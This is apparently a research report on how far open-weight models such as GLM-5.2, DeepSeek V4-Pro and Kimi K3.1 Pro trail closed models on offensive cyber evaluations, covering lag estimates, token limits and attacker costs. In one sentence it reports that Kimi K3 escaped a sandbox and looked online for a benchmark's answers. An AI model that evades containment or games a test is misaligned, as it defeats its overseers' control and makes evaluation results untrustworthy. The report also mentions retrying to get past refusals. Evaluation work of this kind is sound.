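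That is reassuring, but eight expert tasks are too few for a fine comparison. If a model always solved four of them and never solved the other four, the formula AISI used in its December 2025 report would give that 50% score a standard error of nearly 20 percentage points. The same pattern across all 70 tasks would give a standard error of about six points. Comparisons between models on the same tasks are somewhat more precise, but AISI could still miss a ten-point difference at expert level.

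AISI's American counterpart, CAISI, used different tests and also found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) bases this comparison on a cyber rating that combines each model's results from several hacking benchmarks. GLM-5.2 scored lower on CTF-Archive, a set of 285 difficult puzzles. It solved 39%, while Opus 4.6 had solved 46% when CAISI evaluated DeepSeek's model two months earlier.

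The five-month figure for V4-Pro is less certain. Clark reads AISI's chart as placing V4-Pro between GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Opus 4.5. Matching V4-Pro with Opus 4.5, as the backward rule requires, gives a lag of five months, while matching it with GPT-5 would give about eight. CAISI matched it with GPT-5 and estimated a lag of about eight months, but across five fields, not just cyber. On CTF-Archive, CAISI estimated V4-Pro's score at 32%, well below that of Opus 4.6.

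### The Last Ones

AISI's best-known cyber range, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network of about 20 computers split into four sections, or subnets. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. The later steps include tampering with the company's system for building software and stealing data. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours for the whole attack.

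The model starts with access to the network, so the range does not test whether it could get in from outside. AISI gave each model ten runs of up to 100 million tokens and averaged the number of steps it completed.

GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, where it stalled. UK AISI and CAISI also give step 11 as GLM-5.2's average in their joint assessment of Kimi K3. Opus 4.6 had averaged 16 steps in AISI's April results. AISI judged that GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, released just under seven months earlier.

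On the range, V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier, so it trails closed models there by at least seven months. The lag may be longer, because Sonnet 4.5 was behind the best closed models at hacking even when it was new, and one of those may have beaten V4-Pro's result before Sonnet 4.5 did. AISI names no closed model that V4-Pro matched, so the lag has no known upper limit.

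| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model with similar results | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Narrow cyber tasks | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Narrow cyber tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | none named; below Sonnet 4.5 | at least 7 months |

The estimate of four to seven months therefore describes GLM-5.2, which trails by four months on the narrow tasks and seven on the cyber range. AISI's opening summary applies the estimate to both models, but V4-Pro's lag falls within it only on the narrow tasks. The best open model is the right basis for an estimate if a defender wants to know what anyone can download. But GLM-5.2 did not exist until June. If V4-Pro was the best open model available in April, an estimate made that month would have been five months to more than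 seven.

None of the four models in these range comparisons completed the attack. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first to do so, in three of its ten attempts in April 2026. The seven-month figure is based on how far models got before they failed, but a network owner may care more about when an open model can complete the attack.

### Why AISI gives the ranges less weight

The ranges are weaker evidence because there are so few of them. AISI had only two in May 2026. In July it reported that results on its other ranges were broadly consistent with those on The Last Ones, but gave no figures.

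The design of a range adds to the problem. A model that fails one narrow task can still attempt the other 69, but a model that cannot get past step 11 of The Last Ones scores 11, even if it could have completed most of the remaining 21 steps. Running the attack ten times does not help much, since the model meets the same obstacle each time. Statistically, the whole range is close to a single task, and *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) counts it as one, against 71 tasks in its version of the narrow set.

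A few steps can therefore change the lag a lot. If GLM-5.2 had completed another five steps on average, it would have matched Opus 4.6 on the range as well, and both tests would have given a lag of four months. The steps also differ in difficulty. The trade news site TechInformed notes that the later ones need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge.

The cause of GLM-5.2's stall is also unknown. The model may have lacked a hacking skill, or it may have lost track of a long operation, for example by forgetting what it had already tried. Either would produce the same flat line on a chart of steps against tokens.

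The scaffold could also cause failures. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, far less than a run of 100 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues describe how AISI's software has the model summarise the earlier part of the run, then replaces the original text with the summary. If a summary left out a stolen password, the attack could fail several steps later even if the model knew how to use it.

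AISI could separate these explanations by starting GLM-5.2 at the step where it stalled and giving it everything it would have gained from the earlier steps. Success would suggest that the model has trouble with long operations, while failure would suggest that it lacks a skill the step requires. AISI did something similar on another range for its December 2025 report, testing models separately on each of the first three stages of a nine-stage attack. It has not published such a test for GLM-5.2.

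The limited evidence suggests that GLM-5.2 had trouble with long operations. It equalled Opus 4.6 on the narrow tasks at every level, so it does not seem to have lacked hacking skill in general, though the 70 tasks may not include the skill it needed at that step. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, reaches a similar view of a later open model, attributing the remaining gap less to security knowledge than to reliability and efficiency over long operations. Clark takes AISI's range result as a sign that open models can look strong yet generalise less well than closed ones. He offers this as an impression, and he is a co-founder of Anthropic, which sells several of the closed models in the comparison.

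If GLM-5.2 mainly has trouble with long operations, a person could divide an attack into short pieces and give them to the model one at a time. The four-month lag on narrow tasks would then be the better guide to attacks with human help, and the seven-month lag would apply to attacks the model carries out alone. If the model instead lacks a skill, it needs help from someone who has that skill, and fewer attackers could provide it.

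Neither test measures the lag on well-defended networks. The ranges have no security staff to respond to attacks and no defensive software, and a model faces no penalty for setting off alarms. An open model that matches a closed one under these conditions might do better or worse than it on a well-defended network.

### Whether the gap narrowed

AISI's older figure of six to ten months comes from its internal tests of open-weight models released from January to September 2025. AISI has not published which models it tested, how many there were, how far each one lagged or which closed models they matched, so outsiders can examine only the newer estimate.

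The 2025 and July 2026 figures probably both include the narrow tasks. AISI describes the 2025 testing as similar, and it chose the 70-task subset to allow comparisons with the past. It does not say whether the 2025 figure also includes cyber ranges.

If the 2025 figure covers only narrow tasks, the comparable 2026 figure is four to five months. The lag has then narrowed more clearly than in the headline figures, because the shortest lag in 2025 was longer than either narrow-task lag in 2026. If the 2025 figure includes cyber ranges, the evidence is mixed. GLM-5.2's lag of almost seven months on The Last Ones would have been ordinary in 2025, and V4-Pro's might have been too. Either way, all the published evidence of narrowing comes from the narrow tasks.

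Two models are also a small sample. Lags in 2025 already differed by as much as four months from one model to another, so two short lags in a row could be luck. Suppose that nothing had changed since 2025 and that each model's lag was a random draw from the same spread. If AISI tested n models in 2025, the chance that the two new ones would have the two shortest lags of all is

2 ÷ ((n + 1)(n + 2)).

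That is one in six if AISI tested two models in 2025, one in 15 if it tested four and one in 45 if it tested eight. Chance would be an unlikely explanation for the narrow-task results if there were eight earlier models, but quite a plausible one if there were two.

The calculation also assumes that AISI chose its models the same way in both years. AISI picked the two 2026 models as likely leaders among open models. If the 2025 group included weaker models, that alone would have made their lags longer, and the gap could appear to narrow even if the best open models were no closer to the closed ones.

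The results for these two models also don't establish whether the gap was still closing in mid-2026. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 came out two months after DeepSeek's V4-Pro and had a shorter lag on both tests, but that may be because Z.ai was better at training a model to hack.

Later measurements do not suggest that the gap narrowed further. The AI Security Institute judged in December 2026 that it had broadly held. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used different tests and found a lag of six to seven months for Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3. The lag on short hacking tasks most likely fell by a few months between 2025 and mid-2026 and then stopped falling. Closed models were improving faster by then, so a shorter lag does not necessarily mean a smaller difference in capability.

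### Elicitation

AISI thinks its tests probably underestimate the open models slightly, because it made no special effort at elicitation (prompting, equipping and tuning a model to perform as well as it can).

The December 2025 report describes how AISI staff spent two weeks improving the scaffold for one leading model. They refined the tool it used to run commands, added known attack patterns to its instructions and reorganised the scaffold for longer tasks. With the same 2.5 million tokens per attempt, the model's success rate on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points. The same scaffold cut token use to about 13%.

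AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* found that each doubling of the token limit adds roughly the same number of percentage points to a model's success rate. The cut in token use to 13% is equivalent to halving it almost three times, so two weeks of work on the scaffold helped the model about as much as doubling its token limit three times.

Better scaffolds would shorten the lag only if they helped open models more than closed ones. AISI does not report that it tailored its July set-up to the closed models either, so extra work might have raised all the scores together. Open models do have the advantage that anyone can train them further. AISI often cannot do this with a closed model, even through the developer's own service. A criminal group that trained GLM-5.2 on hacking tasks might get more out of it than AISI did, but AISI has not measured how much more.

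Refusals had little effect on the scores. V4-Pro sometimes declined a narrow task, usually in reverse engineering, and AISI got past these refusals by retrying a few times. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber questions but none of ten exploit-writing tasks. AISI's tasks are more like the exploit-writing tasks, since they also ask the model to solve a technical problem.

### Token limits

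The limit of 2.5 million tokens is low for current models. AISI keeps it so that new results remain comparable with old ones, and because the strongest models would solve nearly all the tasks without it. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that raising the limit to 50 million tokens increases the time horizon of closed frontier models, at an 80% success rate, from about two hours to 14. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a low limit cuts off the longest ones first.

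Newer models also gain more from extra tokens than older ones do. When AISI allowed 50 million tokens, its trend line for the closed frontier over the past year was about 60% steeper than at 2.5 million. If closed models gain more from extra tokens than open models do, a low token limit understates the lag.

AISI checked for this by repeating the comparison with all 96 narrow tasks and 50 million tokens per task. Both open models still matched the same closed models, which is good evidence that the lags of four and five months do not depend on the low limit. However, even 50 million tokens did not bring out everything the closed models could do. McFadyen and colleagues tested ten closed models on AISI's narrow tasks, and all ten were still improving at 50 million tokens.

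The limit of 100 million tokens on The Last Ones may make GLM-5.2's lag look smaller than it is. McFadyen and colleagues found that three of the five closed models they studied on the range, including Opus 4.6, were still making progress at 100 million tokens. Sonnet 4.5 had levelled off early, apparently because it lacked the ability to go further. GLM-5.2's stall at step 11 looks more like Sonnet 4.5's result than Opus 4.6's. With a higher limit, Opus 4.6 would probably have pulled further ahead, and if Opus 4.5 had done the same, GLM-5.2's lag on the range would have been more than seven months.

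More elicitation might have shortened the lag, while more tokens might have lengthened it on the range, so the two weaknesses in AISI's method work in opposite directions. AISI says it probably underestimates open models' maximum capability, but this does not imply that the true lag is shorter than the published one.

### What equal spending would change

McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models at the same token limit, as AISI did in July. But the same number of tokens can cost very different amounts on different models. AISI used the developers' advertised prices to compare the cost of each open model with that of the closed model it had matched on the narrow tasks.

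| Comparison | Closed model | Open-weight model | Closed cost ÷ open cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One range run of 100 million tokens | Opus 4.6: $85 | GLM-5.2: $46 | 1.8 |
| One range run of 100 million tokens | Opus 4.5: $85 | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $1.19 | 71 |
| One narrow task | Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 | 2.5 |
| One narrow task | Opus 4.5: $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $0.28 | 45 |

The estimated costs per narrow task are based only on tasks that both models in a pair solved on every attempt. AISI ran the open models through other providers, so the amount it paid may have differed from these estimates.

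V4-Pro is so cheap largely because DeepSeek charges less for repeated text. During a long run, a model keeps rereading the record of its earlier work, and developers discount text their servers have already processed. In May 2026, CAISI listed DeepSeek's price as $1.74 per million tokens of new input and $0.0145 per million tokens of repeated input. At those rates, a range run of 100 million tokens would have cost at least $1.45, even if all of them had been repeated input. AISI's figure of $1.19 therefore implies that DeepSeek had cut its prices by July, and the ratios in the table could change again as quickly.

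An attacker with a fixed budget could use the savings to make more attempts. Irregular has proposed measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If Opus 4.5 solves a task every time for $12.50, V4-Pro is cheaper as long as it succeeds more than once in 45 attempts. GLM-5.2 would have to succeed about two times in five to be cheaper than Opus 4.6. In practice, both would need somewhat higher success rates, because AISI's costs come from tasks that were easy for the models, and a model tends to use more tokens on tasks it has difficulty with.

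Equal spending would help V4-Pro far more than GLM-5.2. It would give V4-Pro a token budget 45 times as large, or about five and a half doublings, which is nearly twice the gain from AISI's two weeks of work on the scaffold. GLM-5.2's lower price on the narrow tasks would allow only 1.3 doublings. If the extra tokens lifted V4-Pro to the level of Opus 4.6, its lag on narrow tasks would fall from five months to between two and three. That assumes V4-Pro would keep improving with more tokens as the closed models do, which AISI has not shown.

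More attempts help only if each one has some chance of success. Suppose V4-Pro had a 2% chance of completing The Last Ones in a single run. For the price of one run with Opus 4.5, an attacker could make 71 runs, and the chance that at least one would succeed is

1 − 0.98^71 ≈ 76%.

However, 71 runs achieve no more than one if they all fail at the same step. GLM-5.2's stall suggests that more spending alone would not have enabled it to complete the range, so equal spending would probably reduce the lag on narrow tasks more than the seven-month figure.

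The price difference also depends on which closed model is used for comparison. CAISI compared V4-Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a small closed model from OpenAI with similar overall ability. Across seven benchmarks, V4-Pro ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. The very large ratios in AISI's figures come from comparing V4-Pro with one of Anthropic's large, expensive models.

Price differences don't matter much for an attack on a single valuable target. Even $85 is little to pay for work that would take an expert 20 hours, so an attacker would choose the most capable model available. Price matters more to someone who wants to attack thousands of poorly protected networks. At AISI's prices, $10,000 would pay for about 120 full-length range runs with Opus 4.6, 220 with GLM-5.2 or 8,400 with V4-Pro.

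## Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro: did open models reproduce the jump of spring 2026?

The AI Security Institute's (AISI) July 2026 estimate did not establish whether or how soon open models would repeat the gains that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made in the spring. AISI counts these gains among the largest it has seen on long attacks. MLex's *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* reports an AISI warning that open models could soon match those gains.

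Open models reproduced the jump within about seven months. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reproduced part of it in July. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November, did about as well as a closed model that Anthropic had released in June, after the jump.

### Kimi K3 in July

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and released the weights on 27 July. They take up 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison (2026). That is far too much for an ordinary computer, so most people who want to run K3 themselves have to rent servers.

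Four days before K3's weights came out, AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of its hacking ability. One of their two tests was The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a company network. The other was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University that measures how far a model gets toward building a working exploit, a program that takes advantage of a known flaw. Its 41 tasks use recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The final stage is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target.

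In the results table, the leading US models' ExploitBench score comes from Shen (2026), *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, and the other figures come from AISI and CAISI.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% on average |
| ExploitBench tasks with full code execution | – | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
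| The Last Ones, average steps out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| The Last Ones, complete attacks in ten runs | 0 | 1 | 6 and 7 for the best two |

K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench entirely through partial progress, since it completed none of the 41 exploits. It could still succeed occasionally, because a model with a 7% chance on each task would fail all 41 about one time in 20. But the leading models succeeded on about half the tasks, and luck can't explain a difference that large.

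K3 completed all 32 steps of The Last Ones in one of its ten runs, which raised its average a good deal. The other nine runs must have averaged about 15 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, from February, averaged 16 in AISI's earlier tests but never completed the attack.

K3's one complete attack in ten runs matters more to the owner of a network than its average result. UK AISI / CAISI conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone tells it to and gives it initial access. In April, Mythos Preview had completed the attack in three of ten runs. If the two models were equally likely to succeed, Mythos Preview would still get at least three of their four successes about 29% of the time, so ten runs each are too few to show that K3 was worse on this range. K3 was clearly behind the best closed models of July, which completed the attack in six and seven runs.

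AISI and CAISI call the assessment preliminary. They ran only some of their tests because of how K3 was hosted, and CAISI's combined cyber score for K3 has a wide margin of error because it uses ExploitBench alone. The US models ran with their system-level safeguards off, and K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks, so the scores compare the models' capabilities. The public would get less help from the US models than these scores suggest, because the public versions have their safeguards on.

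The assessment doesn't give a lag in months or name an earlier closed model that K3 had caught up with, but AISI's older results on The Last Ones allow a rough estimate. By average number of steps completed, K3 is closest to Opus 4.6, which came out between five and six months before K3's weights. The first closed model to complete the whole attack, as K3 did once, was Mythos Preview, which was only three to four months older than K3. The longer estimate is more reliable because the shorter one depends on a single successful run.

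The security company Irregular ran its own copy of K3 on CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage attacks. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model had scored zero on it. Closed models first solved some of its challenges in early 2026. K3 was the first open-weight model that Irregular saw solve one, roughly four to seven months later, depending on what "early 2026" means. K3 solved nothing on FrontierCyber, a harder set in which models look for unknown flaws in real software.

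### Kimi K3.1 Pro in the autumn

The strongest models were completing nearly 90% of the steps in The Last Ones, so the range was becoming too easy to distinguish between them. AISI had built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's cyber defence authority. In December, AISI reported that K3.1 Pro performed comparably to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on three new ranges with stronger security measures. No open-weight model had reached that level before. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range.

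New ranges are a better check on a Kimi model than a public benchmark, because Moonshot could hardly have tuned its model for networks that AISI had only just built, and a solution is much less likely to be online. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that in August K3 escaped from a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and looked for a benchmark's answers online.

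Mythos 5 came out in June 2026. Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro through its apps and programming interface on 23 October, and published the weights in November on its *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site. The lag is therefore about four months to the launch and five to the weights, and the second figure is the relevant one for misuse.

Both figures depend on Mythos 5 being the first closed model at this level. AISI uses it to represent the closed frontier of June, but Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5 might also have matched K3.1 Pro on the new ranges. If so, the lag is two months longer.

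| Closed model taken as the match | Lag to launch (October) | Lag to weights (November) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | 4 months | 5 months |
| Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 6 months | 7 months |

The results on The Last Ones favour a match from June over one from April. By July the best closed models were completing that attack about twice as often as Mythos Preview had in April. Closed models were evidently still improving after the jump, so the April models would probably have done somewhat worse than Mythos 5 on harder ranges. However, "comparably" allows some margin, so a slightly weaker model might also have qualified. A match from before April is unlikely, because Opus 4.6 had averaged only half the steps on a much easier network.

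All four figures lie within the four to seven months that AISI estimated in July, so its judgement that the gap has "broadly held" does not depend on the choice of match. The gap may even have narrowed somewhat on long attacks. The fairest comparison for K3.1 Pro is with GLM-5.2, which lagged by nearly seven months on The Last Ones. K3.1 Pro improves on that only if its own lag is closer to five months than seven. The data are too limited to show whether it does, because each comparison includes only one open model and the two use different cyber ranges.

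The forward rule addresses the jump more directly. Assuming Mythos 5 is at least as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, open-weight models took about seven months from April to reach Mythos Preview's level. They may have taken less time, because K3 had already completed The Last Ones once in July, and AISI's comparison does not show when between July and November an open model reached that level.

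### How Moonshot closed the distance

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with much more post-training, rather than a new model trained from scratch. Post-training is the later stage in which a developer improves a model that has already learned from a large body of text. Much of the work was reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that succeeded. Moonshot did this across hundreds of fields at once and launched K3.1 Pro 14 weeks after K3.

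This is evidence that the jump did not require a new and much larger model. K3 was already very large, with 2.8 trillion parameters, but the gain between July and October came from further training. Anyone could download K3 from late July, so another organisation with enough computing power and skill could have tried to improve it in the same way, whatever Moonshot decided to do with K3.1 Pro.

Moonshot also says that it deliberately limited the model's hacking ability. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the company's tests had shown that the ability to find and exploit flaws rose steadily as post-training grew. The company traced the rise to security material in its general training data and security exercises in its reinforcement-learning tasks. It removed both before the open release and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

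To measure the effect, Moonshot used an unpublished in-house test of recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. A model had three attempts at each task and had to achieve arbitrary code execution. Constantin also gives Moonshot's results for K3 and for DeepSeek's rival open model, V4.1-Flash. All four percentages are multiples of 1/21, so the test probably has only 21 tasks.

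| Model | Score | Tasks solved, if there are 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 18 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% | 19 |

If that is right, the model completed two fewer tasks without the data. A drop at least that large would occur about one time in three even if removing the data had no effect. If the removal did cause the drop, it undid a sixth of the improvement over K3, or two to three weeks of progress at Moonshot's pace between July and October.

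The absolute scores are hard to interpret. K3 solved a third of Moonshot's tasks but achieved full code execution on none of the 41 in ExploitBench. Moonshot's test is probably much easier, perhaps partly because the model gets the program's source code and a short hint. K3.1 Pro's 81% score does not mean it can exploit four in five real flaws.

Moonshot said it aimed not to extend the absolute frontier of hacking ability with an open release. It says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. Maier points out that outsiders cannot check this claim on a private test. AISI's result is consistent with K3.1 Pro not extending the frontier, since closed models had reached its level at least four months before its launch. The result gives less support to the claim that K3.1 Pro remains behind older closed models, because it was about level with a June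 model on the three ranges.

The removal did not keep K3.1 Pro below the closed frontier of June. It may have had more effect on skills that AISI's ranges test less directly. Moonshot measured whether the model could write an exploit for one known flaw, while completing a range also requires exploring a network and keeping track of a long operation. General training in coding and tool use probably improves those abilities even if the data includes no security exercises. Filtering may work better for subjects such as virology, where the dangerous knowledge is easier to separate from the rest.

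Removing the data also has limited value after an open release, because recently disclosed flaws are public and a user with K3.1 Pro's weights could train it on exercises built from them. Returning to 90.5% would require solving only two more tasks, whereas Moonshot's own training added ten. By Moonshot's count, the version of K3.1 Pro it held back solved only one more task than a rival open model.

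### The closed frontier in December

K3.1 Pro matched the closed models of June, but closed models had improved again before its weights came out. On 1 December the AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had solved Zero Energy, its hardest range to date. Zero Energy has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and lacks that range's planted attack route, so the models had to find weaknesses that AISI had not put there on purpose.

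GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time. Within a few months, therefore, OpenAI's public models became able to solve the range reliably.

GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The article cautions that OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, the simulated company had no security team watching for intruders, and an error in the set-up gave the model a head start. The result is still a large advance on April, when Mythos Preview completed a weakly defended network in only some of its runs.

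The range that K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 failed to complete is probably Zero Energy, since AISI had called it the hardest a week earlier. If so, the best open-weight model could not finish an attack that the best closed models finished every time, and the lag does not reflect that difference.

Some general benchmarks also don't show the gap. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, Moonshot AI reports 65.7% for K3.1 Pro and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. An organisation that judged the gap from this test would conclude that open models had caught up, and would badly underestimate what GPT-6 Astra can do inside a network.

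Moonshot's launch post compares its model with GPT-6 Astra, so GPT-6 Astra dates from 23 October at the latest. If an open-weight model takes about seven months to match it, as happened after April, then by late May 2027 anyone will be able to download a model that can solve Zero Energy. One earlier jump is weak evidence for that date. The ranges are harder now, and a company would have to be willing to publish a model at that level. The NCSC says organisations must reassess their resilience now, as Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

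## How the estimates compare with other measurements

Other organisations' estimates of the lag range from about three to ten months. Most overlap with those of the AI Security Institute (AISI), which are four to eight months for general capability and four to seven for cyber. Epoch AI has published two estimates for general capability and one for cyber. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, usually names the American model that an open model most resembles, and the lag is the time between the two models' release dates. In May 2026, WeirdML's developers, who run a private test of machine-learning programming, compared open and closed models on 17 benchmarks and estimated separate lags for public and private benchmarks.

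| Measurer | Date | Capability tested | Rule | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | December 2025 | General, from outside data | Forward | 4–8 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber | Backward, allowing near matches | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | Average distance between the open and closed curves since 2023 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | Daily average since January | 4 months |
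| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyber (GLM-5.3) | Counted back from October | 6–7 months |
| WeirdML's developers | May 2026 | General, public benchmarks | Score thresholds | 4–6 months |
| WeirdML's developers | May 2026 | General, private benchmarks | Score thresholds | 8–10 months |
| CAISI | May 2026 | General (DeepSeek V4-Pro) | Most similar US model | about 8 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | General (GLM-5.2) | Most similar US model | about 6 months |
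| CAISI | July 2026 | Cyber (GLM-5.2) | Most similar US model | about 4 months |
| Lyptus Research | 2026 | Cyber (GLM-5) | Time horizons | 5.7 months |

### Epoch AI's index

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* puts results from many benchmarks on a single scale. A plain average would be unfair, because models take different tests and 60% on a hard test can mean more than 90% on an easy one. Epoch AI instead fits a curve to all the results at once:

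expected score = σ(α × (C − D)).

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. The function σ is the same one METR uses for its time horizons. Two models can be compared even if they have no benchmarks in common, as long as other models' results link those benchmarks. Setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150 fixes the scale.

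Adding new results to the index changes the scores of models already in it. OpenAI's o3 scored 144 in October 2025 and 147 in May 2026, although the model was the same. Scores from different editions of the index are therefore not comparable, and a lag has to be calculated from scores in a single edition.

The estimate rose from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026, but this is weak evidence that the gap widened. The unrounded October figure was 3.5 months, and Epoch AI gives it a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The October figure also averages over nearly three years, while the May figure covers five months.

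In the May data, the lag also depends heavily on the matching rule. Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, has 151.6 points, between GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). The backward rule would match it with Gemini 3 Pro and give a lag of five months, while the forward rule would count from GPT-5 and give more than eight. Epoch AI reports an average of only four months because it counts an open model as matching a closed one whenever the difference in their ratings could plausibly be noise. The ratings are noisy enough that K2.6's interval, from 148 to 159 points, is wider than the average gap of eight points between open and closed models.

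Epoch AI's cyber index works the same way but uses only cybersecurity tests. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give the scores behind Barry's estimate of six to seven months. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 160, which puts it between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and two models from April, GPT-5.5 (162) and Claude Mythos Preview (165). The best closed models of October, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, both scored 171. Some of these scores come from only a few tests.

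Epoch AI's estimate of six to seven months looks longer than AISI's mainly because it counts to late October rather than to mid-August, when Z.ai launched GLM-5.3. AISI would count to the launch, which puts GLM-5.3 about four months behind the April models. AISI found the same lag for GLM-5.2 on short cyber tasks.

### CAISI's cyber score

CAISI also combines several benchmarks, using a method that UK AISI / CAISI describe as "inspired by Item Response Theory". Exam boards use this theory to compare candidates who sat different papers. It estimates an ability for each candidate and a difficulty for each question, here a model and a task. In its simplest form, on CAISI's scale,

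odds of solving a task = 10^((ability − difficulty) ÷ 400).

A lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten, where the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If a model has a 20% chance of solving a task, its odds are 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25. A model 400 points stronger has odds of 2.5, which gives it a 71% chance (2.5 ÷ 3.5). A model 200 points stronger has odds about 3.2 (10^0.5) times as high as the first model's, which gives it a 44% chance.

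The same lead looks much smaller on an easy task. If the weaker model succeeds 90% of the time, 400 more points raise the rate only to 99%. So a gap of a few percentage points near the top of a benchmark can reflect a large difference in ability.

A difference in solve rates can also be converted into points. On CTF-Archive, CAISI's set of difficult hacking puzzles, GLM-5.2 solved 39.3% and GPT-5.5 solved 70.5%. Their odds of solving a puzzle are 0.65 and 2.39, a ratio of 3.7, which corresponds to about 230 points. The true gap in ability is probably larger, because the set includes puzzles so easy or so hard that both models get the same result.

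The method can usefully fill in missing results. CAISI ran DeepSeek's V4-Pro on only some of the CTF-Archive puzzles and used those results to estimate the full score. CAISI also keeps two older benchmarks, Cybench and CVE-Bench, in the calculation so that it can plot models from different years on the same chart.

A single number for all kinds of hacking hides differences between them. GPT-5.5 scored higher than Mythos Preview on CTF-Archive (70.5% to 65.6%) but much lower on ExploitBench, a test of exploit writing (40.7% to 57.2%), so which model ranks higher overall depends on the mix of tests. An open model that trails one of them by four months on CTF puzzles could trail it by a different amount on exploit writing.

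### American against Chinese models

CAISI's charts plot score against release date separately for American and Chinese models, so the horizontal distance between the two sets of results is a lag between countries. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that CAISI judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model in its September 2026 assessment. They liken GLM-5.3's ability to build complete exploits to that of Mythos Preview, a model made by their employer, Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the comparison. Epoch AI's cyber index partly supports the comparison, putting GLM-5.3 only five points below Mythos Preview.

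A lag between countries equals the lag between open and closed models only if the best open model is Chinese and the best Chinese model is open. The first condition does not always hold. In late 2025 CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, then the most capable Chinese model, alongside OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. On Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, GPT-5 scored 73.5%, gpt-oss 49.5% and K2 Thinking 40.0%. The best Chinese model therefore trailed GPT-5 by 33.5 percentage points on that test, while the best open model trailed it by 24. On CVE-Bench, which uses known software flaws, K2 Thinking was the better of the two open models.

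Closed Chinese models could violate the other condition, but so far they have made little difference among the top models. On Epoch AI's general index, for example, Alibaba's closed Qwen3-Max, released in September 2025, scored slightly below an open Qwen3 model released two months earlier.

WeirdML's developers repeated their analysis with Chinese open models only. The results hardly changed for the period since July 2024, when Meta released Llama 3.1. Before that, the Chinese models were notably further behind. CAISI's results for Chinese models are therefore a fair guide to open models for now, but would stop being one if Z.ai or Moonshot kept its best model private.

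### Private and public benchmarks

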